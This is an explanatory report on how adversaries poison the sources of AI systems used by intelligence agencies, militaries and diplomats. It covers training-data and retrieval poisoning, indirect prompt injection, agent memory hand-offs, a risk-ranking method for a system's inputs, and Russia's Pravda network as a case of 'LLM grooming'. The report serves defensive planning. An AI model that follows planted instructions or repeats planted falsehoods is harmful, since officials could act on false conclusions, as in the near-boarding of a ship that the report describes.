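# Attacks on the information sources of AI systems used in intelligence, diplomacy and military planning

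## What it means to attack an AI system through its sources

Governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to summarise foreign news for intelligence analysts, combine reports with satellite images for military staffs, and draft papers that reach ministers and commanders. AI appeals to them because there is so much material to read. US defence officials say that a single military platform, the Maven Smart System, processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). No staff could check that much against the originals. An adversary who can change what such a system reads may therefore be able to change what officials believe, without breaking into a network or persuading anyone directly. In a *source attack*, an attacker deliberately adds, alters or withholds information so that an AI system reaches a conclusion the attacker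 wants.

Adversaries have long tried to deceive intelligence services. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name for the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence in *AI and expertise* as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to gather and interpret information because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations. AI adds a further delegation, from the analyst to a machine. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reports that Zachery Tyson Brown, a former US defence intelligence officer, compares analysis to a jigsaw puzzle that someone else keeps sabotaging by stealing pieces and slipping in pieces from a different puzzle. When software sorts the information, an adversary can try to mislead the software, and a single misled system may serve thousands of analysts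 at once.

### How a language model and an agent take in information

A language model, the core of today's chatbots, is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It draws on two stores of information to answer questions.

An AI model gets some of its information from training. Developers run a vast body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it predicts the next piece of text well. The training text stops at a certain date. The version of Microsoft Copilot that Johansson and Riihonen (2025) questioned for a NATO symposium, in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, had learned from text up to October 2023. The model retains what it learned as a pattern spread across its numbers, so a falsehood that gets in during training is hard to remove. John Beieler, AI lead at the US Office of the Director of National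 Intelligence, told Bajak in 2024 that no developer could make a model forget one piece of information and guarantee the result.

The other store is whatever reaches the model along with the question. It includes the user's words, the operator's standing instructions, any attached files, and documents that the surrounding software fetches from the web or a database when the question is asked. To fetch documents, a process called retrieval, the software turns the question into a search, ranks the passages it finds, and copies the best-ranked ones into the model's input. The model then writes an answer from them, often with citations. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a simple case, an army chatbot for recruiters called Staff Sgt. Star, which draws on a curated collection of approved army procedures. Somebody has vetted everything in that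 collection, but anyone who can publish a page can try to get it fetched by a system that searches the open web. Once someone notices a false document in a database, though, an administrator can delete it in minutes.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps by itself, such as searching, reading, calling tools and writing a report. Each of these abilities opens another way in:

- Tools connect the agent to databases, sensors and other software, and whatever they return becomes new reading matter.
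- Saved memory carries notes from one session into the next.
- Other agents send messages, which the receiving agent reads much as it reads a document.

Suppose an agent reads a false page about a troop movement and saves a one-line note. A second agent later reads the note and writes a briefing, without seeing the page or any sign that it was dubious. Agents lose some of the information's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since, at every hand-over unless the designers make them pass it on.

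Agents and models also produce conclusions that none of their sources contains. MeriTalk reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom. A military AI system receives maintenance schedules, supply data, readiness figures and deployment plans, and someone asks it which units will struggle in the next 60 days. The system infers an answer that appears in no single file. Lee worried about secrecy, because the inference may be more sensitive than the data. But one altered schedule could also change the whole assessment, and a reviewer could not expose the false conclusion by searching the files for it, since a true conclusion would not appear in them either.

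### What counts as a source attack, and what does not

An attacker can corrupt the material a model learns from, which is called training-data poisoning, or place false material where a system will fetch it when answering, which is called retrieval poisoning. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document so that the system follows them instead of the user's. An attacker can also feed false readings to a sensor, or remove true material so that little remains except the attacker's own.

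Propaganda aimed at people overlaps with attacks on an AI system's sources, and one false article can serve both purposes. They differ in their intended reader. A propagandist needs to attract the public's attention and stir its emotions, while pages that no human ever opens may be enough for a source attacker. In a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Amyn Jan and Mitzi Perdue argue that governments face misinformation directed at the systems they rely on for decisions. They open with an imagined ceasefire violation that an AI system wrongly confirms, and they claim that such systems treat repetition as proof. They may well be right, but they rely on an account of AI agents conversing in an online forum and on an unnamed engineer, and they cite no study, so the claim remains a hypothesis to test.

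Attacking an AI system's sources also differs from breaking into a network. An intruder needs access that the owner has not granted and usually leaves traces that a security team can look for, while a source attacker may only need to publish something and wait for the system to collect it. The two can combine, as when an intruder enters a database to alter what an AI system will later read. But a defence that only watches the network will miss an attack that arrives through normal collection.

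The most troublesome distinction is between a source attack and a hallucination, which is a false statement that a model produces without an attacker's involvement. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said that because generative AI hallucinates, it is best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend"; Bajak lists poisoning by adversaries as a separate worry. The damage from an attack and a hallucination can look the same. This spring US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because a chatbot had falsely identified its cargo, according to a CNN report relayed by the Hindustan Times, and nothing in that account points to an attacker.

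Analysts usually check a model's claim by opening the document it cites. This catches hallucinations, since an invented claim is generally not in the document, but it misses claims that an attacker has planted there. The analyst also has to ask who wrote the document and whether a second report that agrees with it rests on a separate observation or on a common origin. Counting matching documents cannot establish this property, known as source independence.

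Hallucinations also lack direction, whereas an attacker chooses the subject and the moment. In principle this helps an investigator, because an error that comes and goes when someone repeats the question is more likely to be the model's own. But this is weak evidence. Johansson and Riihonen got different suggestions from Copilot on different days for no apparent reason, and search results vary too, so a planted page may appear in one run and not in the next. One of Copilot's suggestions to them was to use retrieval as protection against both hallucinations and attacks. This is sensible advice for hallucinations, but it can help or harm a defence against attackers, because retrieval from a store that nobody controls gives them a place to put their material.

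### Three aims

The hardest aim to achieve is planting a specific false conclusion, such as that a brigade has moved or that a shipment contains weapons parts. The attacker has to guess what officials will ask, get false material into the system's answer, and keep better evidence from outweighing it. Success also depends on nobody noticing the false material before officials make a decision.

Delay is easier because the attacker does not need anyone to believe the material. A flood of contradictory or suspicious reports forces people to check them by hand and uses up already scarce computing power. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that the department lacked the capacity for all the AI it was taking on (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). He was describing ordinary growth in demand. An attacker who adds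 to that load during a crisis only has to delay the answer by some hours.

An attacker may also want officials to lose trust in the system, so that they ignore a true warning or go back to reading everything themselves. One proven manipulation could be enough to destroy that trust, since nobody would know which earlier answers it had affected. The trust is already fragile. Linda Weissgold, a former CIA deputy director for analysis, told Bajak that no president would accept an assessment solely because a black box had produced it.

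These aims conflict because an attacker who wants the system to reach a false conclusion must keep the attack secret, while exposure helps one who wants to damage trust in the system. An attacker who wants only to damage trust could announce an attack that never took place. Catching an attempt therefore does not always defeat it. A planner who discovers a false report can keep it from misleading decisions, but having to tell ministers that the system accepted the report as true may reduce their trust in the system.

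### Intelligence agencies

Most public information about government use comes from officials' remarks, often made at industry conferences and reported by the trade press. The user counts and success stories below therefore come from the agencies themselves, and nearly all are American.

The best-documented system that reads open sources is the CIA's Osiris. SiliconANGLE's *The CIA says it's building a ChatGPT-style generative AI chatbot* (September 2023) reported the agency's plan to build a chatbot for open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information. Bajak found that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024. It wrote annotated summaries, let analysts ask follow-up questions, and ran on several commercial models that the CIA would not name. Mulchandani told Fortune (2024) that it was the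 only such system the agency had disclosed.

Ewbank (2024), who ran the CIA's digital innovation directorate until early 2024, describes Osiris in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. She stresses that it helps specialists make sense of a mass of material and does not produce analytic products. She adds that this material is itself the output of AI workflows, and that the CIA uses AI to sort, translate and transcribe. An analyst who reads an Osiris summary may therefore be several machine steps removed from the original broadcast or article, and any of those steps can introduce a distortion. In August 2026 the trade outlet ExecutiveBiz still described Osiris as in use across all 18 agencies. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reports that the CIA has renamed the directorate Ewbank led and taken away its open-source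 duties.

The CIA's AI "co-workers" are mostly still a plan. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director, said they would be part of every CIA analytic platform within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that they will help draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends, while people keep the important decisions. If the assistant that checks a finding reads the same sources as the assistant that wrote it, a planted document will get past both. Ellis also disclosed that AI had already written one intelligence report without human involvement, but Semafor's account doesn't give the report's subject or source material. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within ten years, according to ExecutiveBiz.

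The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has a language model, ChatDIA, which runs on the government's top-secret network, according to ExecutiveBiz. ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* reports that the agency is updating ChatDIA to work with agents and with the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that connects AI applications to outside systems. Kinney, the agency's chief AI officer, said that how agents should interact with one another was a question of tradecraft that needed more work. Public accounts of ChatDIA do not list its information sources. The DIA is also exploring the use of AI with open sources. Eric Miller, its open-source adviser, spoke of using AI to sift tens of millions of pieces of data and then automating the reports, so that more of them go out faster.

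The US intelligence community's attitude to the risks of adopting AI has changed quickly. In 2024 Bajak wrote that the community was adopting AI cautiously, and Beieler warned against deploying a model and discovering unforeseen behaviour years later. In June 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). In a memo that month, the White House told the agencies to speed up. The National Security Agency plans an AI mission centre, due to be fully working in January 2027, according to Collins.

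### Military planning

The Maven Smart System is a decision-support system, which means that it gathers and interprets information for a person who decides. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 and worked on with Google to recognise targets in battlefield data. The software company Palantir now develops Maven, which combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by 22 September, after the war with Iran began. Stanley said that it had helped US forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which shows how heavily commanders rely on the system but not how often it was right.

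Terrill reports that since 1 October every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, can have access to Maven. Marines also now file their situation reports through a Maven application, so one unit's report becomes input to the next planner's software. Maven has spread from intelligence into logistics, readiness and budgeting, and ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* quotes Stanley as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. This is much more convenient for users, but those who used to compare several separate systems have lost chances to notice that one of them disagreed with the others.

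It is less clear how much open-source material Maven takes in. Officials mostly name the military's own feeds, though satellite imagery can also come from private firms. The Belfer Center notes that Ukraine used another Palantir tool to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence.

GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a portal that gives staff at the Defense Department (which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War) access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. It handles sensitive but unclassified work, and officials do not intend its models for combat, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). The army's XVIII Airborne Corps has, however, used it for planning. Nine writers used it to produce a complete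 operations order for an exercise in six weeks, work that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

Harper reported that officials at a conference on 22 September put the number of users at 1.7 million, about half a million of them using generative AI almost daily. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher figure from the same week. The 1.7 million was probably out of date, since the department had already announced it in August and a weekly count cannot exceed the total. By April, staff had built 100,000 agents on the platform. The department plans to extend frontier models, the most capable on the market, to its secret and top-secret networks.

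OpenAI says that data on GenAI.mil stays inside the government environment and does not train its public models. This protects against leaks, but not against a false document that an employee downloads in good faith and uploads to the portal. Any classified network that takes in outside reporting has the same weakness. AI agents also increase the risk by speeding up work. MeriTalk describes an agent that cut one cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, and another that cut a reporting task from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Some of the time saved was surely drudgery, but during some of it a person was looking at the material and might have noticed something odd.

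All this follows from the Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy, which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released in January 2026. The accompanying memo, quoted in the Hindustan Times, committed the department to giving three million military and civilian staff access to leading models "at all classification levels". The department presents the new chatbots as part of that strategy, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* reports that a parallel effort to connect the department's data already covers 800 sources, and that the effort's leaders expect every component to share its data.

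A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial products, according to the Hindustan Times. If so, experiments on public chatbots provide some evidence about government systems too. But the claim comes from one anonymous official, and a copy of a model can use very different sources from the original.

### Diplomacy

In diplomacy, the case relies more on inference. In 2024 the US State Department gave its staff a chatbot, StateChat, for office work such as drafting, translating and summarising. It is not publicly known how much StateChat or any other AI tool shapes the department's reading of a foreign government's intentions.

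AI-assisted findings have reached diplomats through the intelligence agencies. In 2019 a contractor working on an operation called Sable Spear used AI to trace the illicit Chinese fentanyl trade, mostly from internet and dark-web data, and used generative AI to summarise the evidence for possible criminal cases. US officials then shared the results with the Chinese authorities and urged a crackdown, Bajak reports. Nobody has suggested that those findings were false, but the episode shows how material that anyone could have posted online can pass through an AI system and become the basis for one government's demand to another.

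A Harvard study group, whose work the Belfer Center published, examined the future use of AI in crisis diplomacy and in what it calls militarised bargaining, where states use or threaten force to get their way in a dispute. The group expects AI to improve situational awareness and speed up decisions, but warns that relying on it too much could cause unintended military engagements and leave less time for a diplomatic solution. Johansson and Riihonen discuss a more modest use, in which a model plays the other side so that negotiators can practise, and they cite earlier research in which language models escalated simulated conflicts unpredictably. A model used for practice can mislead a trainee, but one that interprets an opponent's signals during a real crisis would be a far more valuable target, because the opponent writes much of the model's input.

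## Listing what each system reads and ranking the risks

A planner who has to protect one of these systems must first find out what it reads. The staff who run it can usually list what they connected to it, but much of what reaches a model comes through connections other people made. It helps to work backwards from a recent assessment, listing everything that could have changed it.

### The source inventory

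The planner produces a source inventory that lists every input to one system and records who can write to each input, how fast a change there reaches an output, and which decision that output informs. The table below shows an inventory for an imaginary agent that helps a naval headquarters choose which merchant ships to stop and search. The times are rough and would differ between systems.

| Input | Who can write to it | Time until a change affects an answer | Decision it feeds |
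|---|---|---|---|
| Training data of the underlying model | Anyone whose pages the developer collects | Months, until the next model arrives | All of them, faintly |
| Fine-tuning data (extra examples that fit the model to naval work) | The contractor's staff, and whoever wrote the examples they borrowed | Weeks | How suspicious a ship looks |
| Document store of port records and old briefings | Headquarters staff, and the outside authors of anything they upload | Minutes to hours | Whether a ship goes on the watch list |
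| Live web | Anyone | Minutes to days | Background on owners and cargo |
| Commercial ship-tracking feed | The supplier, and the crews whose transmitters produce the data | Seconds to minutes | Where to send a patrol |
| Classified reporting, in an internal cable archive | Cleared officers, who pass on what their own sources tell them | Hours | Whether to board |
| Saved memory | The agent itself, from whatever it read earlier | The next session | Whatever the agent works on next |
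| Other agents | Their operators, and anyone who can write to their inputs | Seconds | Whatever the receiving agent drafts |

People who don't own an input may still be able to write to it. A company owns the ship-tracking feed, but the positions in it come from transmitters aboard the ships, so a crew can enter a false position without hacking anything. Classified reporting has a similar weakness, since a cleared officer may unknowingly pass on an informant's lies. If the system also reads the output of other agents, the planner has to list the inputs of every connected agent before knowing who can write to the system.

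An attacker who wants to affect a decision this week will look for inputs where a change takes effect within hours, though the defender can often cut those inputs off just as quickly. Poisoning training data is too slow for most crises, because the attacker must plant false material before knowing what officials will ask.

The last column records the decision each input feeds, because the harm from a false input depends on how it is used. A false page about a ship's owner does little harm in a background note but a great deal in an order to board the ship. Where one input feeds several decisions, the planner should record the most serious one.

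A real inventory would be much longer. The Maven Smart System takes in imagery, drone video, radar data and signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions), according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Each of these types of data probably covers many separate feeds with different operators.

Agents make the list harder to complete because they choose which sources to read. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies and describes agents that follow a pattern called ReAct, short for "reason and act". The model reasons about its task, uses a tool, looks at the result and decides what to do next. A single workflow can include search engines for internet-connected devices, a service that checks suspicious files,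 and crawlers for the dark web. Nobody can know in advance which pages such an agent will open, but the planner can list the tools the agent may use and then read the logs of past runs to see which pages it opened.

An inventory should also give the age of each record and the other databases that can correct it. US records still classified a school in Minab, in southern Iran, as a military site when a missile strike hit it on 28 February 2026. The strike killed at least 168 people, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times. The site had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily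 on manual input.

Imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, all starting from the same wrong classification, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting on an unpublished Pentagon investigation. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an adversary tampered with the record, but a false entry planted in the same database might have passed the same reviews. A column for links between databases might have shown the planner where a correction would get stuck.

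### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that a false claim from a chatbot had set armed forces moving. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. One of CNN's sources called it "entirely false".

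US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. Schuler (2026) reports in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst missed the mistake and used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

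The formatting may have done as much harm as the wrong answer, because people have some doubts about a chatbot's reply, but a report in the usual layout looks like the work of an intelligence service. Officials only worked out later that AI had produced the contents, which suggests that the report wasn't labelled as AI-generated.

Commanders treated the report as accurate. Military aircraft took off, and two of CNN's four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board. Officials then checked the underlying intelligence more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation before anything happened at sea. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits more experienced analysts with catching the error. Nobody has said publicly what made them look again. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*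 says there is no information about which checks the report had passed earlier, so an outsider can't tell whether a procedure caught the error or someone looked again by chance.

The account comes entirely from four people whom CNN did not name. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, whose report appears in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to judge how large the error was. Many outlets repeated the story, but all relied on CNN's investigation.

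Most retellings say the chatbot combined the open and classified material, while The Indian Express says the analyst fed both into it. If the chatbot fetched the material, it had its own access to stores of intelligence, and a planner would need to include each of them in the inventory. If the analyst pasted it in, the planner could find out what the chatbot had read only from a record of the conversation.

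Nobody alleges an attacker was involved. The Maritime Executive calls the error a hallucination, and CNN's sources said similar mistakes had happened before. The case is useful to defenders because an attacker could use the same path. Someone who wanted the ship stopped could have falsified the manifest or published false pages about the owner, and the claim could have reached commanders through the same later steps.

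A planted document might have made the final check fail, because it would have supported the chatbot's conclusion when officials examined the underlying intelligence. They would also have had little time for the check. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that some officials think AI adds to the pressure on analysts to work faster, that younger analysts are more likely to trust the tools, and that there is no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

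### Ranking the inputs

An inventory of any size has more entries than a planner can protect at once. One simple way to rank them is to multiply four figures:

*Risk = chance that the adversary can place material × chance that the system uses it × chance that review misses it × consequence*

Each chance assumes the step before it succeeded. The consequence is a score out of 100 for the damage if officials act on the false conclusion. The figures below are invented and cover three of the naval agent's inputs.

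| Input | Adversary can place material | System uses it | Review misses it | Consequence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 80 | 8.6 |
| Ship-tracking feed | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 60 | 9.0 |
| Internal cable archive | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 90 | 1.0 |

Almost anyone can publish a web page, but the agent will use only some of what it finds, and a reviewer will probably be wary of an unfamiliar site. Falsifying a ship's position takes more effort, but the agent constantly consults the ship-tracking feed. Very few adversaries can reach the cable archive, but reviewers would tend to accept false material planted there, much as they accepted the old classification of the school in Minab.

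The ship-tracking feed ranks first, but its lead depends on a guess that reviewers miss 50 per cent of the false tracks. If they miss 40 per cent, the feed's score falls to 7.2 and the open web ranks first. The two change places at 48 per cent, and nobody can estimate a reviewer's error rate precisely enough to tell 48 per cent from 50. The feed's lead is therefore a weak reason to spend the budget there.

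Ranges are more candid than single figures. If reviewers miss between 30 and 70 per cent of false tracks, the feed's score is between 5.4 and 12.6, and the web's 8.6 is well within that range. The archive clearly ranks lower, because its score would reach only 1.4 even if reviewers missed everything planted in it. On these figures, the planner should look at the web and the feed before the archive, and the order of those two doesn't much matter.

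Most of the measurements needed for better figures do not exist. More than twenty of the studies that Palmieri and colleagues reviewed name hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system hallucinates. It reported a rate of 4 per cent, under conditions that the survey describes as favourable and non-reproducible. The survey also found that researchers had tested agents only with no adversary trying to mislead them. Researchers have studied verification and reporting far less than collection and analysis, so the least evidence is available for the chance that review misses something, the guess that reversed the ranking above. Palmieri and colleagues selected studies partly by expert judgement, and a different search might find tests they missed.

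Two studies tested models on cybersecurity knowledge and threat analysis, but neither measured how often a model would use a document that somebody had planted. The first, cited by Palmieri and colleagues, was a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge in which GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 91.25 per cent against an average of 72.24 per cent for human experts. The second asked models to sort through unstructured material, search further and write a report, as threat analysts do. No model reached a standard that analysts would accept when describing complex attackers or writing the report.

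Even excellent measurements would go out of date, because an attacker responds to a defence by looking for another input. Suppose the planner halves the chance of an attacker placing false data in the ship-tracking feed, from 0.5 to 0.25. The feed's score drops to 4.5, and the total for the three inputs should fall from 18.6 to 14.1. The attacker then shifts effort to the open web and raises the chance that the agent uses a planted page from 0.3 to 0.45. The web's score rises to 13.0 and the total returns to 18.5, so the planner has spent money but only moved the risk. Working out how the attacker would respond to each defence, and redoing the table on that assumption, is more useful than making the estimates more precise.

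Adversaries can also list sources. Schuler reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disrupted an Iran-linked actor who had used Claude to help build a system for tracking US naval forces from public information, apparently for targeting. The actor's material included transponder identifiers for ships and aircraft, searches for commercial satellite images, and an inventory of websites that expose naval movements. An inventory like this would also give an attacker a fair idea of which public sources another navy's systems read.

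### How inventories fail

Staff use tools that nobody has listed. The Hindustan Times notes that CNN could not establish whether the analyst's chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot was GenAI.mil. If the analyst used a commercial chatbot unofficially, it might not have appeared on any inventory.

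Official chatbots reduce but don't remove the temptation to use unofficial ones. Logs from a government network don't record what an analyst types into a private phone, and people who fear punishment will keep quiet when the planner asks, so the planner may have to promise that nobody will be punished for an honest answer. Unofficial use also sends analysts' questions through a company's servers, which several studies in the survey by Palmieri and colleagues describe as unacceptable for sensitive work. An attacker who learned those questions would have to guess much less about what to plant.

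Developers rarely publish a full list of what they trained a model on, and the CIA would not name the commercial models behind its Osiris chatbot. The planner can therefore often write only "unknown" beside training data, and should then assume that anyone on the internet could have contributed to it.

Companies that sell finished analysis can be just as opaque. The Chinese firm MizarVision claims to have located weapons deployed in the Middle East before the war with Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the firm does not disclose the sources of the satellite images, aircraft signals and ship signals it analyses. A customer who buys analysis from two such firms can't tell whether both started from the same raw data.

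Users and suppliers may also each expect the other to check the data. Some US military staff reportedly expected Maven to detect stale or inconsistent intelligence before the Minab strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, said it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express reports that Palantir has since developed functions for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. Until someone has tested those functions against planted records, a planner would be wise to name a person responsible for checking each input.

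Perhaps the least visible failure comes from copying. An analyst saves a web page to a case file on a secret network, a colleague quotes it in a cable, and an AI agent later retrieves the cable as classified reporting. A classification marking limits who may see a document, not whether it is true, but readers easily take it as a sign that somebody has vetted the contents. AI output can enter classified stores in the same way. The false report about the Chinese ship had already circulated as a standard intelligence product, and any copy that nobody withdrew could become a source for the next system that looks up the ship.

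Copying can also overturn the ranking. The cable archive scored only 1.0 because the adversary's chance of placing material in it was estimated at 2 per cent, which is plausible if that requires breaking in or recruiting an insider. But if staff regularly copy web pages into the archive, the adversary only has to publish something they consider worth keeping. If the chance rises to 20 per cent and the other figures stay the same, the archive scores 10.1, ahead of both the feed and the web. A planner can test this with little effort by drawing a hundred cables at random and tracing how many rest on something anyone could have posted.

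## Judging who would attack and what they want

Whether false material can reach one of a system's sources depends partly on who is trying. A foreign intelligence service might recruit a clerk who can write to a headquarters' cable archive, while a protest group can do little more than publish web pages. A planner can assess every possible attacker in the same way:

- **Access:** which of the system's inputs the actor can write to, directly or through someone else.
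- **Skill:** whether the actor can produce material that the system will select and a reviewer will accept.
- **Motive:** what the actor gains from a false conclusion, a delay or a loss of trust.
- **Evidence of intent:** what the actor has written, bought or done that points to a plan to mislead machines.

Evidence of intent is the hardest to find. A journal article on the subject shows interest, a contract or an internal order shows a plan, and an operation caught with its instructions would prove intent. Discussions of intent also tend to confuse different activities. Many propagandists use AI to write material for people, but this does not mean that they are trying to influence AI systems. An actor who does want to influence public chatbots may have no plan to deceive a government's own system.

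### Russia and the Pravda network

Most of the evidence of intent concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. VIGINUM, the French government service that counters foreign information operations, exposed it in February 2024 as part of a larger system called Portal Kombat. *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst, linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea. TigerWeb's owner has "dubious links" with the Russian-backed government there, according to *the pravda network*, DFRLab's online dashboard that tracks the sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, describe the network as based in Moscow.

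Software copies all of the network's articles from Russian media such as RT and TASS and from Telegram channels, then translates them, sometimes so badly that BRICS becomes "BRIKS". The operators react quickly to events, and launched a site about Syria shortly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) records that they were still active in February 2026, when more than twenty of the sites carried an unsupported story that Ukraine's president had told Belgium's prime minister that the front line was "catastrophic".

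VIGINUM first found five domains. By February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US organisation that studies disinformation, knew of 182 domains and subdomains, which it grouped into 97 sites. For roughly the same period, CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* gives 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, gives 87 sites. Hanhijärvi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*, puts the number above 200. The totals differ partly because some sources count domains or subdomains and others count sites.

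Most articles are in English, but the network also publishes in French, German, Georgian and Catalan, according to Myth Detector's *Pravda Network*. Hanhijärvi adds Irish and Welsh, and notes that languages with a small online presence are easier to manipulate. Such languages are prone to data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable material that a few unreliable pages dominate the results.

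The best-known figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles a year, is an extrapolation published in the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The project's researchers counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours, multiplied the mean, 213.4, by 97 sites and scaled the result up to a year. They give the product as 20,273, but it is about 20,700, which would bring the annual figure nearer to 3.8 million.

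The sample is a bigger problem, because one site, in Serbian, produced 1,112 of the 2,134 articles. Without that site, the estimate would fall to about 2 million. But the sample also missed some of the busiest sites, including the one aimed at the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours. The American Sunlight Project's own announcement of the report gives a more cautious figure of "at least 3 million".

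Later accounts have confused this yearly rate with other figures. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) says 3.6 million articles were published in 2024, although nobody had counted that year's articles. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, from spring 2025, gives a running total of more than 3.7 million, from the network's own data. Myth Detector gives a total of 5,089,708 by 8 August 2025, and ISD more than 5.8 million. If the spring and August totals were compiled the same way, the network added about 1.4 million articles in four or five months, a rate of 3.3 to 4.2 million a year. The American Sunlight Project's estimate therefore looks about right, despite its small sample.

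Few people seem to read these sites and channels. The site aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, averaging 29 seconds. At the rate measured the following month, it would have published more than fifty articles per visit. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, their scrolling often fails, and pictures overlap the text, whereas RT's own site is easy to use. The American Sunlight Project found no sign that the operators were trying to gain readers, although VIGINUM had found that they optimised the pages for the crawlers that search engines use to collect web pages automatically. The American Sunlight Project inferred that the main audience was machines. It called the technique *LLM grooming*, meaning mass publication intended to influence large language models (LLMs) more than human readers.

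DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) adds that the English-language site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes the whole site easy to copy, and that some pages have reached a public archive used to train models.

The American Sunlight Project also cites timing as evidence. It dates the network's creation to February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release. But a footnote in the same report gives early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and ISD gives 2014. The dates may refer to different parts of Portal Kombat. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the timing is weak evidence.

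Other explanations fit the same facts. The American Sunlight Project itself suggests that the operators may simply want to saturate the internet, or to expose people to a claim in several places, because repetition makes a claim more believable. People can come across the material without visiting the sites. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to them in 44 language editions of Wikipedia.

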